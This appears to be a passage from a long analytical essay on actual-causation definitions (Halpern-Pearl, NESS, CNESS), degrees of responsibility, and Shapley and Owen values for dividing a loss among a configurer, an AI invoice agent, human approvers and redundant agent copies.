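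Chains also produce an absurd result. Take a day on which the agent rejects the forgery and the clerk pays it, so A = 0 and H = 1. Then A = 0 directly causes PA = 0, which (with H = 1) directly causes PH = 1, which directly causes the loss. The NESS test makes the agent's correct rejection a cause of the loss. Beckers treats this as unacceptable and adds a condition. His *counterfactual NESS* definition, or *CNESS*, counts X = x as a cause of Y = y if

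- X = x NESS-causes Y = y along some path p, and
- for some other value x′, X = x′ would not have NESS-caused Y = y along p or along any path that uses only variables from p.

The agent's rejection leads to the loss through PA and PH. Had the agent submitted, the loss would have come through PA alone. PA is already on the actual path, so the rejection is not a cause. When both parties submit, the agent's submission leads to the loss through PA. Had the agent not submitted, the loss would have come through PA and PH. PH is not on the actual path, so the submission is a cause.

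The two families of tests are more alike than they look. *Counterfactual Spaces* describes the necessary element of a sufficient set as the philosophy behind Halpern and Pearl's work. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out, however, that Halpern's later definition has no sufficiency clause comparable to Pearl's probability-based measures, a gap that Beckers addresses. Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, also uses sufficient sets, for agents that move at the same time. His method finds the joint moves that led to the outcome, then separates them into minimal sets that were each enough to produce it.

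### A discarded draft

Beckers has a counterexample to the modified version. We can reproduce it in the parts order example just by making the evening program a fallback that runs only if the operator has not pressed "send".

- F = not O
- L = (D and O) or F

As before, the AI writes the bad draft and the operator discards it. The fallback program runs and wastes the money. Under the modified version:

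- [D ← 0]: the operator still sends nothing, the program runs, and L = 1.
- [O ← 1]: the program stays off but the bad draft goes out, and L = 1.
- [D ← 0, O ← 1]: the operator sends an empty list, the program stays off, and L = 0.

Even with other variables frozen, neither change alone alters the outcome, so the draft and the discarding together form a cause. Because the draft is part of that cause, Halpern's theorem makes it a cause under the earlier versions too. Beckers thinks this is a mistake, and it does look like one, because the operator discarded the draft in both stories, and what triggers the evening program shouldn't affect whether a discarded draft caused anything. The result arises because replacing F with "not O" gives L = (D and O) or not O, which simplifies to L = D or not O. This is the two-approver equation, with a draft and a discarding in place of two sign-offs.

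Under both NESS and CNESS, the draft was not a cause of the loss, since F = 1 was sufficient for the loss without it. Under CNESS, the operator was not a cause either, a result Beckers does not discuss. Discarding led to the loss through F, while sending would have led to it directly. The direct path contains no variables that the path through F lacks, so CNESS's second condition fails. Under CNESS, then, only the program's order was a cause.

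Both problems disappear if the model records whether the AI's order went out. Let G = D and O, so that L = G or F. Under the modified version, the investigator can now hold G at its actual value of 0 and set O to 1, which gives L = 0. The operator's discarding is then a cause by itself, so the pair is no longer minimal and the draft is no longer part of a cause. Under CNESS, sending would have led to the loss through G, which is not on the path through F, so the operator is a cause again. This greatly weakens Beckers's objection, though CNESS still has the advantage that it does not count the draft as a cause in either model.

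Du and Chen guard against the problem differently. Before calculating any counterfactual, their system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. A draft that nobody sent would fail this check. They prove that the check combined with the modified version gives the same answers as a NESS analysis on *monotone* models, which include all their test scenarios. Roughly, in a monotone model, doing more of something never prevents the harm. The proof doesn't cover the parts example, because pressing "send" there both releases the draft and stops the program.

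Beckers takes a further counterexample, the obedient gang, from Rosenberg and Glymour, and it bears directly on configurers. Suppose a manager signs a forged invoice and has configured the agent to sign whatever the manager signs, and one signature is enough:

- A = M
- L = M or A

Setting M to 0 removes both signatures, so the manager alone is a cause. Removing only the agent's signature doesn't change the outcome, and the pair isn't minimal, so the agent is not part of a cause under the modified version. It is a cause under the updated version, NESS and CNESS. The modified version's verdict again depends on the choice of variables. If the model separates the manager's decision from the manager's signature, the two signatures together form a minimal cause, which makes the agent's signature part of a cause. A configurer who wants to share causal responsibility with an obedient agent therefore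 has a reason to prefer the more detailed model.

### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Some cases differ in ways that the equations don't capture. In an example from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The man survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. This has the same form as the two-approver equation, so a test that uses only the equations must treat the antidote as it treats the clerk's sign-off. Yet few people would call the antidote a cause of the man's survival. The same test would also make a supervisor's spot check on a day without forgeries a cause, or part of a cause, of the company's money being safe.

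Halpern and Hitchcock's repair is the ranking by normality that excluded the other 99 doctors in their hospital example. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) they write it as a relation between *worlds*, each of which gives every variable a value: s ≽ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. The dependence condition then gets an extra clause:

the world that results from [X ← x′, W ← w] ≽ the actual world

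An earlier version, in Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), gave every world a numerical rank. The later version allows two worlds to be incomparable, and a world that is incomparable with the actual one fails the clause. To make the spot check a cause, the investigator has to imagine a world where a forgery arrives and nobody checks. If forgeries and spot checks are both unusual, the forgery makes that world unusual and the spot check makes the actual world unusual, so the two are incomparable and the check is not a cause.

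In the simpler model, whether the ranking excludes the discarded draft from the cause depends on what operators normally do. The draft is part of a cause only because of a world in which the AI drafts nothing and the operator presses "send" on an empty list. If operators never do that, the clause excludes that world, and the draft is no longer part of a cause. If company policy is to press "send" every evening, that world is more normal than what happened, and the draft remains part of a cause. Halpern reports a similar difficulty that Schumacher found in an example about a train and two blocked tracks.

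Halpern writes that the ranking applies to the modified version without change, but combining the two can undo the result in the backup case. The agent counted as a cause there because of a world in which the agent submits nothing and the clerk submits, but the clerk's payment still doesn't go through. That world is odd, because nothing would have blocked the payment. Chockler and Halpern consider ruling out the matching world for Billy, in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws accurately, but his rock still misses. If the clause excludes the world with the failed payment, the agent no longer passes alone. The smallest set that passes is then the agent and the clerk together, so the clerk becomes part of a cause. The updated version avoids this because it can use the ordinary world in which neither of them submits.

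The best-known objection to the ranking is that causation looks like a matter of fact, while normality seems partly subjective, as *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2013) points out. The ranking also mixes what usually happens with what ought to happen, and *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) observes that Halpern and Hitchcock separate the two only informally. Halpern and Hitchcock reply in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) that the equations remain the objective core of causation, and that normality also helps determine which events are actual causes.

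This reply is reasonable as an account of how people choose causes, and experiments on norms can test it ("Comparing the calculations with people's judgements"). It works less well for dividing a loss. Suppose that in the basic case the agent's contract required it to submit every invoice from a listed supplier. If the investigator ranks a world in which the agent breaks its contract below the actual one, the agent is no longer a cause, even though the company would have kept its money if the agent had rejected the invoice. A court applying negligence law would consider the contract anyway when deciding whether anyone breached a duty. The ranking therefore counts compliance in the vendor's favour twice, on causation and on breach, and a reader of the verdict can't tell whether the agent made no difference or did nothing wrong. It seems better here to report duty, breach, causation and harm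 separately, as Du and Chen do, because that allows a finding that someone breached a duty but the breach changed nothing.

### Choosing a test

The table gives the verdicts without a normality ranking. "Jointly" means that the events together form a single cause. The fallback program's order is a cause under every test in both draft rows, so the table lists only the draft and the operator.

| Case | But-for | Original and updated | Modified | NESS | CNESS |
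|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | configurer, agent, supervisor | same three | same three | same three | same three |
| Two-approver | nobody | agent, clerk | agent and clerk jointly | agent, clerk | agent, clerk |
| Backup, recording whose payment went through | nobody | agent | agent | agent | agent |
| Many copies | configurer | configurer, every copy | configurer; all copies jointly | configurer, every copy | configurer, every copy |
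| Discarded draft | neither | draft, operator | draft and operator jointly | operator | neither |
| Discarded draft, recording whether it went out | neither | operator | operator | operator | operator |
| Obedient agent | manager | manager, agent | manager | manager, agent | manager, agent |

An investigator should run the but-for test first. Halpern proves that a single event that passes it is a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl versions, and Beckers proves the same for NESS and CNESS. When a party's act passes, nobody needs to argue about which of these definitions to use for that party. If the test excludes someone who seems to have been involved, the investigator should next add variables that record whose act took effect, provided the logs support them. In the table, adding these variables does more to bring the tests into agreement than switching from one test to another.

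Otherwise, the choice depends on how the test will be used. A company deciding what to repair should prefer the modified version, because a joint cause shows which changes must be made together. In the two-approver case, fixing only the agent would not have saved the £900. The modified version is also easier to compute, which helps with long logs. A lawyer will find NESS easier to defend, since it comes from tort law, but should use CNESS wherever one party's holding back might have led another to act. Someone who wants Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility needs a Halpern-Pearl version, because they built their measure on it, while Beckers defines a different degree using CNESS ("Grading each cause").

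If a party wants to rely on what was normal, the investigator can add the ranking in a separate run, using the updated version, and report which verdicts it changed. If two tests still disagree about the AI component once the model records whose act took effect, the report should give both verdicts and name the condition on which they differ.

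## Grading each cause

Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, the agent in the basic case is a cause, and so is one copy among ten in the many-copies case, although only the agent in the basic case could have saved the money by holding back. Chockler and Halpern raise the same problem with an election in which Mr B beats Mr G, by 11 votes to 0 in one version and by 6 to 5 in another. Everyone who voted for Mr B is a cause of his victory in both versions, but a single vote seems to matter more in the close race.

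Their degree of responsibility depends on how far the actual situation was from one in which the event would have made the difference. The investigator looks through the contingencies under which the event passes the original definition, and picks the one that changes the fewest other variables from their actual values. If it changes k variables, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An event that is not a cause has degree 0. Variables that the investigator only holds at their actual values don't add to k.

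At 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one voter can change the result, so k = 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. At 1001–0 the degree falls to 1/501. At 6–5 nobody else has to switch, so each of Mr B's six voters has a degree of 1. The five who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0.

The invoice cases work the same way:

| Case | Party | Other changes needed (k) | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
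| Basic | configurer, agent, supervisor | 0 | 1 each |
| Two-approver | agent, clerk | 1 | 1/2 each |
| Many copies | configurer | 0 | 1 |
| Many copies | each of n copies | n − 1 | 1/n each |

All this assumes that the investigator knows what happened and which equations are right. Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty with a separate measure, blame, which is covered in "Adjusting for what each party knew and could have done". That section also covers Beckers's degree, because it too depends on what the agent believed.

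### Why the degrees are not shares

Multiplying each degree by £900 does not always divide the £900 among the parties, because the degrees need not add up to 1. In the basic case, the three parties would owe £2,700 between them. With ten copies, the configurer would owe £900 and each copy £90, for a total of £1,800. The two approvers would owe £450 each, which does total £900, but only because degrees add up to 1 whenever each of n acts was enough by itself. In the elections, they add up to 11/6 and 6.

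Suppose the company hires a second supervisor, who also lets the invoice pass. Either supervisor could have stopped it, so both have a degree of 1, and the first supervisor's degree is no lower than before. But adding a second approver who can release payments alone halves the agent's degree. The degree therefore falls when the company adds another way to lose money, but not when it adds another safeguard. A vendor who wanted a low degree for its agent would have a reason to recommend the worse design.

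Courts don't treat such numbers as shares either. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Each child has a degree of 1/2, but that doesn't mean each should pay $50. A standard principle of American tort law holds that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay. If breaking the bottle took both rocks, each child has a degree of 1, and Chockler and Halpern leave open whether the law should treat that case differently.

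### How the degree depends on the model

In the usual version of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first. Chockler and Halpern give her throw three different answers:

- If the model has variables only for the throws and the shattering, her degree is 1/2, because Billy's throw has to be absent before hers matters.
- If the model also has variables for whose rock hits, her degree is 1. The investigator can hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0, which costs nothing, and then the bottle survives without her throw.
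- If the investigator rejects that contingency, because it has Billy throwing accurately and missing for no reason, her degree is 1/2 again.

The backup case has the same structure, so the agent's degree is 1 if the model records whose payment went through and the investigator will consider a case where the clerk's payment fails for no reason. Otherwise it is 1/2. A degree of 1, the maximum, is awkward for anyone who hopes that the number measures control, because the agent could not have saved the money by withholding its submission.

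The values a variable can take also matter. Halpern describes two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both back Mr B. If nobody may split a block, only the first voter is a cause. If splitting is allowed, the second voter's degree of responsibility rises from 0 to 1/2, because the first could have split 4–4 and left the second to decide. It would be 1/2 even if the second voter had one vote and the first had 1,000.

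This could easily happen with AI components. Suppose a payment goes through when two models' approval scores total at least 6. The first model gives the forgery 8 and the second gives it 3. If the investigator allows the first score to be only 0 or 8, the second model's degree of responsibility is 0. If the first score can be anything from 0 to 8, the second model's degree is 1/2, even though both models gave the same scores.

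Any mistake in the test for causes also carries over to the degree of responsibility. In the parts order example where the evening program runs regardless, the original definition counts the discarded draft as a cause. The contingency needs two changes, so the draft gets a degree of 1/3 even though nobody sent it. The updated and modified definitions give it a degree of 0.

### The version for the modified definition

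The modified definition forbids changing other variables, so the formula above has nothing to count. Halpern later adapted it, and Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use the adapted form:

degree of responsibility = 1/k

Here k is the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables the investigator freezes to show that it is a cause. If the event belongs to several causes, or several choices of frozen variables would work, k is the smallest total.

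Most of the degrees in the invoice example stay the same. In the basic case, each party is a cause on its own with nothing frozen, so k = 1. The two sign-offs form a joint cause of two events, so each has a degree of 1/2. The n copies form a joint cause of n events, so each has a degree of 1/n, while the configurer keeps a degree of 1.

The backup case does change under the later version. The agent's submission is a cause by itself only if the investigator freezes PH, the variable for the clerk's payment going through, at 0. One event plus one frozen variable gives k = 2 and a degree of 1/2. The agent gets the same degree in the simpler model that leaves out whose payment went through, so the agent's degree is less sensitive to the choice of model than it was under the original version. The clerk's degree still drops from 1/2 to 0 when the model includes whose payment went through.

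Freezing a variable now lowers the degree, though, and the number of variables to freeze depends on how the model divides events into variables. Suppose nine clerks submitted the invoice after the agent, and the system rejected all nine payments as duplicates. The agent's degree is 1/10 if each clerk's payment has its own variable, because the investigator has to freeze all nine, but 1/2 if the model has a single variable for "some clerk's payment went through".

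*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* has a long title but a simple counterexample. 

The 2022 paper describes an assassin who poisons a victim's water at the first of two opportunities. If he would not have used the second opportunity, his degree is 1. If he would have tried again, it is 1/2, because the outcome depends on the first poisoning only if the investigator assumes there is no second attempt. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent that resubmits after a failure gets half the degree of an agent that gives up. Persistence shouldn't lower a party's degree, so the paper leaves a party's own contingencies out of the count, which gives the assassin 1 in both cases. The same method should be used to grade software that retries automatically.

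Alechina and colleagues also grade whole parties instead of single events. If a party controls m of the events in a cause, its degree is m/k, and the party gets the largest value that any cause allows. In their example, a road project fails because nobody performs any of its three tasks. One contractor was to lay the cables, and the other had the tasks before and after. If the cable contractor was unwilling to do the work, all three failures form the cause, so its degree is 1/3 and the other's is 2/3. If the cable contractor was willing but couldn't start, its degree is 0 and the other's is 2/2 = 1.

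Grading parties largely solves the problem of redundant copies. If one vendor controls all ten copies, it controls all ten events in the joint cause, and its degree is 10/10 = 1. If it supplied seven copies and a rival supplied three, their degrees are 7/10 and 3/10. But the investigator must first decide who controls a copy, and the vendor will presumably say that the configurer chose to run ten.

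### Counting more than the nearest contingency

Halpern calls 1/(k + 1) "admittedly a naive definition", and a section of his book *Actual Causality* is titled "A Naive Definition of Responsibility". He suggests several alternatives. One is 1/2^k, which would give each of ten copies a degree of 1/512 instead of 1/10. Another gives each variable a weight and divides 1 by one plus the total weight of the changes, so someone has to choose the weights.

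A third alternative counts how many different changes would make an event decisive. In the block vote with splitting, the first voter has eight other ways to divide the votes, and three of them (3–5, 4–4 and 5–3) make the second voter decisive, so the second voter's degree becomes 3/8. This variant needs no weights, and it at least depends on the size of the blocks, which the basic formula doesn't. Experiments give some support to both kinds of counting as descriptions of how people judge ("Comparing the calculations with people's judgements").

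A card game in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows how much the choice can matter. Two agents play as a team against two opponents, and each player holds cards numbered 1 to 5. Each round turns up a prize card, and the team that plays the higher total wins that card's points. In one game, all four players played the card that matched the prize in every round, so the game ended 0–0. A search found 19 minimal sets of changes that would have let the agents win.

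The first agent could have won by changing only its opening card, while the second needed at least one other card to change as well. Chockler and Halpern's measure therefore gives the first agent a score of 1 and the second a score of 1/2. As the paper's measures included more of the 19 sets, this order reversed and most of the responsibility moved to the second agent, although the facts of the game stayed the same. This was partly because the second agent had three alternative opening cards that could lead to a win through its own play, while the first had only two.

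Counting the ways to change an outcome makes the measure reflect control more closely, but it treats every way as equally available. The careful supervisor and the hurried one both still get a degree of 1.

### Why large models are hard to compute

To find the smallest k, the investigator may have to try many contingencies. Thirty other yes-or-no variables allow about a billion combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. Better algorithms help only in some models. Chockler and Halpern proved that computing the degree is hard in general under the original definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues worked out how the difficulty changes under the updated definition in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014). Alechina and colleagues found that, under the modified definition, the difficulty depends on the form of the equations. If they contain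 only "and", as in the basic case, a computer can find the degree quickly. If they contain "and" and "or" but no "not", checking whether a degree reaches a given level is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem. Models with "not", such as the backup case, can be harder still. The card game experiments used exhaustive search and stopped at four variables. An investigator can do the same, because ruling out every combination of up to four variables shows that an event's degree is at most 1/5.

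### Whether causation comes in degrees

Computing a degree of causation, even perfectly, assumes that one event can be more of a cause than another. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees accept this assumption and build their measure on the NESS test. They list every set of actual acts that was enough for the outcome, then count the sets in which each party's act was necessary. A party's degree is its count divided by the sum of all parties' counts. This is a generalised form of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

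In the basic case, only the set of all three acts is enough to produce the outcome, so each party gets 1/3. With two approvers, each sign-off is necessary only in the set that contains nothing else, so each gets 1/2. With two copies of the agent, three sets are each enough: the configurer's act with the first copy's, with the second copy's, or with both. The configurer's act is necessary in all three sets and each copy's act in only one, so the configurer gets 3/5 and each copy gets 1/5.

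The configurer gets 7/10 of the responsibility with three copies and about 99% with ten. Braham and van Hees's degrees add up to 1, so the configurer's share rises as the copies' share falls. That seems better than Chockler and Halpern's result, in which the copies' degrees fall and nobody else's rises. But a decision to run more copies can move almost all of the responsibility to the configurer, even though one copy would have lost the same £900.

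Kaiserman (2016) takes a middle position in *Causal Contribution*, arguing that causation itself has no degrees but that several causes can contribute to different extents to one *causing* of an effect. Three people who carry a piano upstairs have all helped to carry it, though one may have borne more of the weight. He analyses an event's contribution in terms of probability.

A simple calculation of this kind (not Kaiserman's own formula) gives different grades to parties whom Chockler and Halpern's measure rates equally. Suppose the forged invoice would have had a 10% chance of being paid by some other route without the agent's submission, and a 40% chance of being paid without the supervisor's approval. The submission then raised the probability of the loss by 90 percentage points and the approval raised it by 60. If nothing else contributed, dividing the £900 loss in that ratio would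 assign £540 to the submission and £360 to the approval.

In later work on tort law, Kaiserman argues for partial liability, under which each defendant owes a share of the loss proportionate to how much their wrongdoing contributed to it. This conflicts with joint and several liability. Partial liability would be fairer to a wealthy defendant who contributed little, but the victim would bear the share of any defendant who couldn't pay. Where an AI component is involved, the rule would also have to specify who pays the £540.

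Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* starts from the ethics of war. Some philosophers hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they usually contribute very little to an unjust war. That argument requires causation to come in degrees, and Sartorio doubts that it does. She compares two pairs of assassins, with both members of each pair firing at the same moment. In the first pair, each bullet is enough to kill, and in the second, it takes both. Each assassin contributes more in the second pair if a bigger cause is one closer to being *necessary*, but more in the first pair if a bigger cause is one closer to being *sufficient*.

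The invoice cases raise the same puzzle. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is based on necessity, so the agent scores 1 in the basic case and 1/2 with two approvers. A measure based on sufficiency might divide 1 by the size of the smallest set of acts that includes the agent's and was enough to cause the loss. The agent would score 1/3 in the basic case and 1 with two approvers, which reverses the order of the two cases. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and Chockler and Halpern don't argue for necessity over sufficiency.

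In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein is more concerned with how people use the degrees. She argues that it is unclear which causal relation judgements of moral responsibility rely on, and that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the causal differences that matter morally. In the basic case, for example, the agent started the payment and the supervisor only failed to stop it. That difference may matter morally, but giving both a degree of 1 does not show it.

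People who think causation comes in degrees can point out that scientists and courts routinely compare causes, and that it would be strange if those comparisons measured nothing. Sceptics reply that the comparisons do measure something, such as a change in probability, the size of an effect or the number of changes needed, but that none of these has to be a degree of causation. They add that no single quantity could serve every purpose for which people compare causes.

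Kaiserman's later work offers a way to accept much of this. "More of a cause" might mean that an event made more of a difference, came closer to making one, or contributed to more causings of the effect. These are different quantities, and which is best depends on the purpose. This seems to be the right answer to Sartorio's puzzle, because closeness to necessity and closeness to sufficiency can both be real and still be different things. It is less helpful in a dispute over £900, where each party can pick the quantity that suits it. The parties would need to agree on a measure before the loss, for instance in the vendor's contract.

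### What a sceptic can accept

A sceptic about degrees of causation can still accept every value of k. In the two-approver case, the agent's degree of 1/2 means that its sign-off would have decided the outcome if one other thing had been different, which is true given the equations. The sceptic rejects the further claim that the agent did half as much causing as it would have done with a degree of 1.

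The count is useful without that claim. Chockler and Halpern use it to measure fault tolerance, meaning how many parts of a system can fail before the result changes. Suppose three supervisors check an invoice separately, all three reject it as a forgery, and one rejection is enough to stop the payment. Each rejection has a degree of 1/3 for stopping the payment, which means that any two supervisors could have missed the forgery without a loss. A degree of 1 would mean that the company was relying on one person.

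Comparing degrees below 1 is less useful once the money has gone. One of two approvers has a degree of 1/2 and one of ten copies has a degree of 1/10, but neither could have saved the £900 by acting differently. The numbers differ because more would have had to change before the copy's action decided the outcome. An investigator should therefore report the required changes alongside the number. "The agent's sign-off would have decided the loss if the clerk had refused" is easier to check than 0.5 and harder to mistake for a share of the money owed.

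## Turning degrees into shares that add up to one

If three parties each have a degree of responsibility of 1, an insurer still needs a rule for dividing £900 between them. Courts need percentages too. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how American courts turn a jury's percentages of fault into money. A victim who has a $100,000 injury and was 1% at fault recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence and nothing under contributory negligence. Many states instead deny recovery once the victim's fault reaches a cut-off near 50%. The paper also cites a 2026 Colorado law on discrimination by automated decision systems, which divides fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

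The quickest way to get percentages is to divide each degree of responsibility by the total. In the basic case, this gives each party a third. With ten copies of the agent, the configurer has a degree of 1 and each copy has 1/10, so the configurer gets half and the copies share the other half.

These results look reasonable, but they depend on the formula 1/(k + 1). Under Halpern's alternative, 1/2^k, the configurer's share rises to 98%. Both formulas rank causes in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters if an investigator only wants a ranking. It does matter for dividing money, which also depends on how far apart the numbers are, and nothing about the invoice determines that.

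Rescaling also leaves the degree based on the nearest contingency. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) points out that measures of this kind assign more responsibility to a part of a system that belongs to one decisive set of size three than to a part that belongs to hundreds of size four.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, starts from what every possible group of parties would have brought about. The calculation has three steps:

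1. For each group G, let v(G) be the loss if the members of G act as they did and nobody else acts. In the causal model, this means setting everyone outside G to 0 and reading off L.
2. Put the parties in some order, let them join one at a time, and record how much each adds to the loss on joining. This is the party's *marginal contribution*, v(G with the party) − v(G).
3. Average each party's marginal contributions over all possible orders.

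In the basic case, v is £900 for the configurer, agent and supervisor together and £0 for any smaller group, so whoever joins last adds the £900. Each party joins last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third, or £300. With two approvers, whoever joins first adds the £900, so the agent and the clerk get half each.

With N parties, of whom |G| are in G, the general formula is

share of party i = sum over all G without i of [ |G|! × (N − |G| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(G with i) − v(G) ]

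The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of G join before i.

An investigator could instead ask how much of the loss each group would have *prevented* by not acting. With two approvers, the answers are very different, because either sign-off was enough to lose the money, so neither party could have saved it alone. The Shapley value is the same either way, because the loss a party adds when parties join in one order equals the loss it prevents when they leave in the reverse order. Sartorio's choice between closeness to sufficiency and closeness to necessity therefore doesn't affect the Shapley value.

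The agent's share is still a poor guide to its control. It rises from a third in the basic case, where the agent could have saved the money by itself, to a half in the two-approver case, where it could not.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency:* the shares add up to the whole loss.
- *Symmetry:* two parties that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
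- *Null player:* a party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Additivity:* a party's share of two losses taken together is the sum of its shares of each.

*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* defends conditions like these for firms that fixed prices together. For instance, the division should not depend on the currency, or on whether a court handles several damages separately or jointly. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, but they rely on a different set of axioms from Young (1985). Young kept efficiency and symmetry and added *strong monotonicity*, which says that if a party adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large. Only the Shapley value satisfies these three axioms.

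### Adding copies and approvers

In the many-copies case, the loss needs the configurer and at least one copy of the agent. The configurer adds £900 in every order except those in which the configurer joins first, before any copy. With n copies there are n + 1 parties, so the configurer is first in 1/(n + 1) of the orders. This gives

- configurer's share = n/(n + 1)
- share of all the copies together = 1/(n + 1)

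| Copies | Configurer | All copies together | Copies' part of £900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | £450 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | £300 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% | £81.82 |
| 700 | 99.86% | 0.14% | £1.28 |

In every row, the company loses the same £900, which it would have kept if the AI side had rejected the invoice.

The same numbers appear in Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). In its example, some traders each own a right glove, others each own a left glove, and a pair sells for $1. A single owner of a right glove facing eight owners of left gloves gets 8/9 of the dollar (0.889). Shapley observes that his value favours the "short" side of the market. This makes sense for gloves because the owner of the scarce glove can bargain with eight suppliers. It is hard to see why it should apply to a configurer, who isn't bargaining with copies of a program.

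*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) recommends Shapley values for rewarding teams of language-model agents, partly because an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing extra. This effect is useful for dividing credit, but when a loss is being divided, a vendor can use duplication to reduce its bill.

Adding human approvers also reduces the agent's share. If we take payment rights as given and the loss requires the agent's submission and m human sign-offs, all m + 1 parties are necessary and the agent's share is 1/(m + 1). It owes £450 with one supervisor, £180 with four and £90 with nine. Nine people who approve everything without looking reduce the agent's share as much as nine who check every bank detail. The agent's degree of responsibility, however, stays at 1 no matter how many supervisors the company adds.

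Splitting the agent into parts instead raises the AI side's share. If the basic case has separate variables for the language model and the software that carries out its proposals, and both are necessary for the loss, the AI side has two of the four necessary parties, and its share rises from a third to a half. A vendor would therefore want the investigator to count redundant copies separately but count parts that depend on each other as one.

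The shares are equal in the basic case because all three acts were needed and nothing else in the causal structure distinguishes them. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, propose the *weighted* Shapley value, in which parties whose acts were jointly needed divide the result in proportion to chosen weights. They match it to the two steps by which the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, apportions damages, first by causation and then by responsibility. If the configurer had a weight of 2 and the agent and supervisor had a weight of 1 each, the configurer would owe £450 and the other two £225 each.

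An earlier paper, *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013), bases the second step on each party's degree of misconduct. A court could then give small weights to people whose approval was only a formality. But in the basic case the weights then decide the entire division, and someone has to define misconduct for an AI agent, or decide whose misconduct its weight represents.

### The payment that did not go through

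In the backup case, the agent's payment went through and the system rejected the clerk's. If v depends only on who acted, either of them acting alone would have lost the company £900, and both together lost it £900. These values are the same as in the two-approver case, so the clerk would owe half the loss, £450, even though the clerk's payment never left the account.

In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez sort overdetermined cases into types before applying the Shapley value. The investigator needs a similar step here, because the Shapley formula cannot recover a distinction that v leaves out. The investigator can restore the distinction by holding fixed the fact that the clerk's payment did not go through, as in Halpern's modified definition. Then v is £0 for the clerk alone and £900 for any group that includes the agent. This makes the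 clerk a null player and the agent's share 100%.

*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) provides some support for this repair. Doron-Arad and Mossel study credit for work that someone could have produced in several ways, such as a software feature built on an existing library or written from scratch. They prove that any rule satisfying the four axioms must use the Shapley value of the route actually taken, and that the value of other routes cannot affect the credit. Counterfactuals may still help define what each group contributed to the actual route, as they do in the invoice case.

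The same paper proves that such a rule can reward bad choices. Suppose a programmer can write a poor feature alone or build a far better one entirely from a colleague's work. Under fair credit, she gets credit for the full value of the poor feature and none for the better one, so she has a reason to write the poor one. Her choice can leave users with an arbitrarily small fraction of the value they could have had.

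When the outcome is a loss, there is a similar incentive to involve other people. If payment rights are taken as given, an agent that pays an invoice directly bears the whole loss. An agent that first asks a clerk to click "approve" bears half, even if the clerk never reads anything.

### Grouping parties into blocks

The Owen value, Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the Shapley value, deals with copies by grouping parties into blocks. The investigator still averages marginal contributions, but only over orders in which the members of each block join one after another. It keeps efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition, but replaces symmetry with two conditions, one for parties within a block and one for whole blocks. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives its formula and axioms.

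As a result, each block's total equals the Shapley value it would get as a single party. If the configurer is in one block and all the copies are in another, each block gets half, whatever the number of copies. With 700 copies, the AI block owes £450, or about 64p per copy. Similarly, putting all the approvers in one block keeps the agent's share at half, however many people sign.

Someone has to choose the blocks, though. Suppose the loss needs the configurer, the supervisor and at least one of ten copies:

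| Blocks | Configurer | Supervisor | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% |
| The copies | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The copies; the configurer and supervisor | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| The configurer and copies | 45.5% | 50% | 4.5% |

There is a case for each grouping. The ten copies could be grouped together because they run the same software and fail in the same way. The configurer and supervisor could form one block because they may work for the same company. The copies could also go in the configurer's block, since the configurer decided to run ten of them. The AI side owes between about £14 and £450, depending on the grouping chosen.

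The choice of blocks can also decide whether a victim recovers anything. Suppose the company sues the agent's vendor over the basic case, under a rule that bars victims who are more than half at fault, and that the court treats causal shares as percentages of fault. If the configurer and supervisor count separately, the company's share is two thirds and it recovers nothing. If they count as one block, its share is half and it recovers £450.

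A workable rule would be to put acts in the same block if a single decision would have changed them all. Ten copies with the same model version and prompt would count as one block, while copies from two vendors would not. The parties should agree on this rule, as well as the measure, before a loss occurs.

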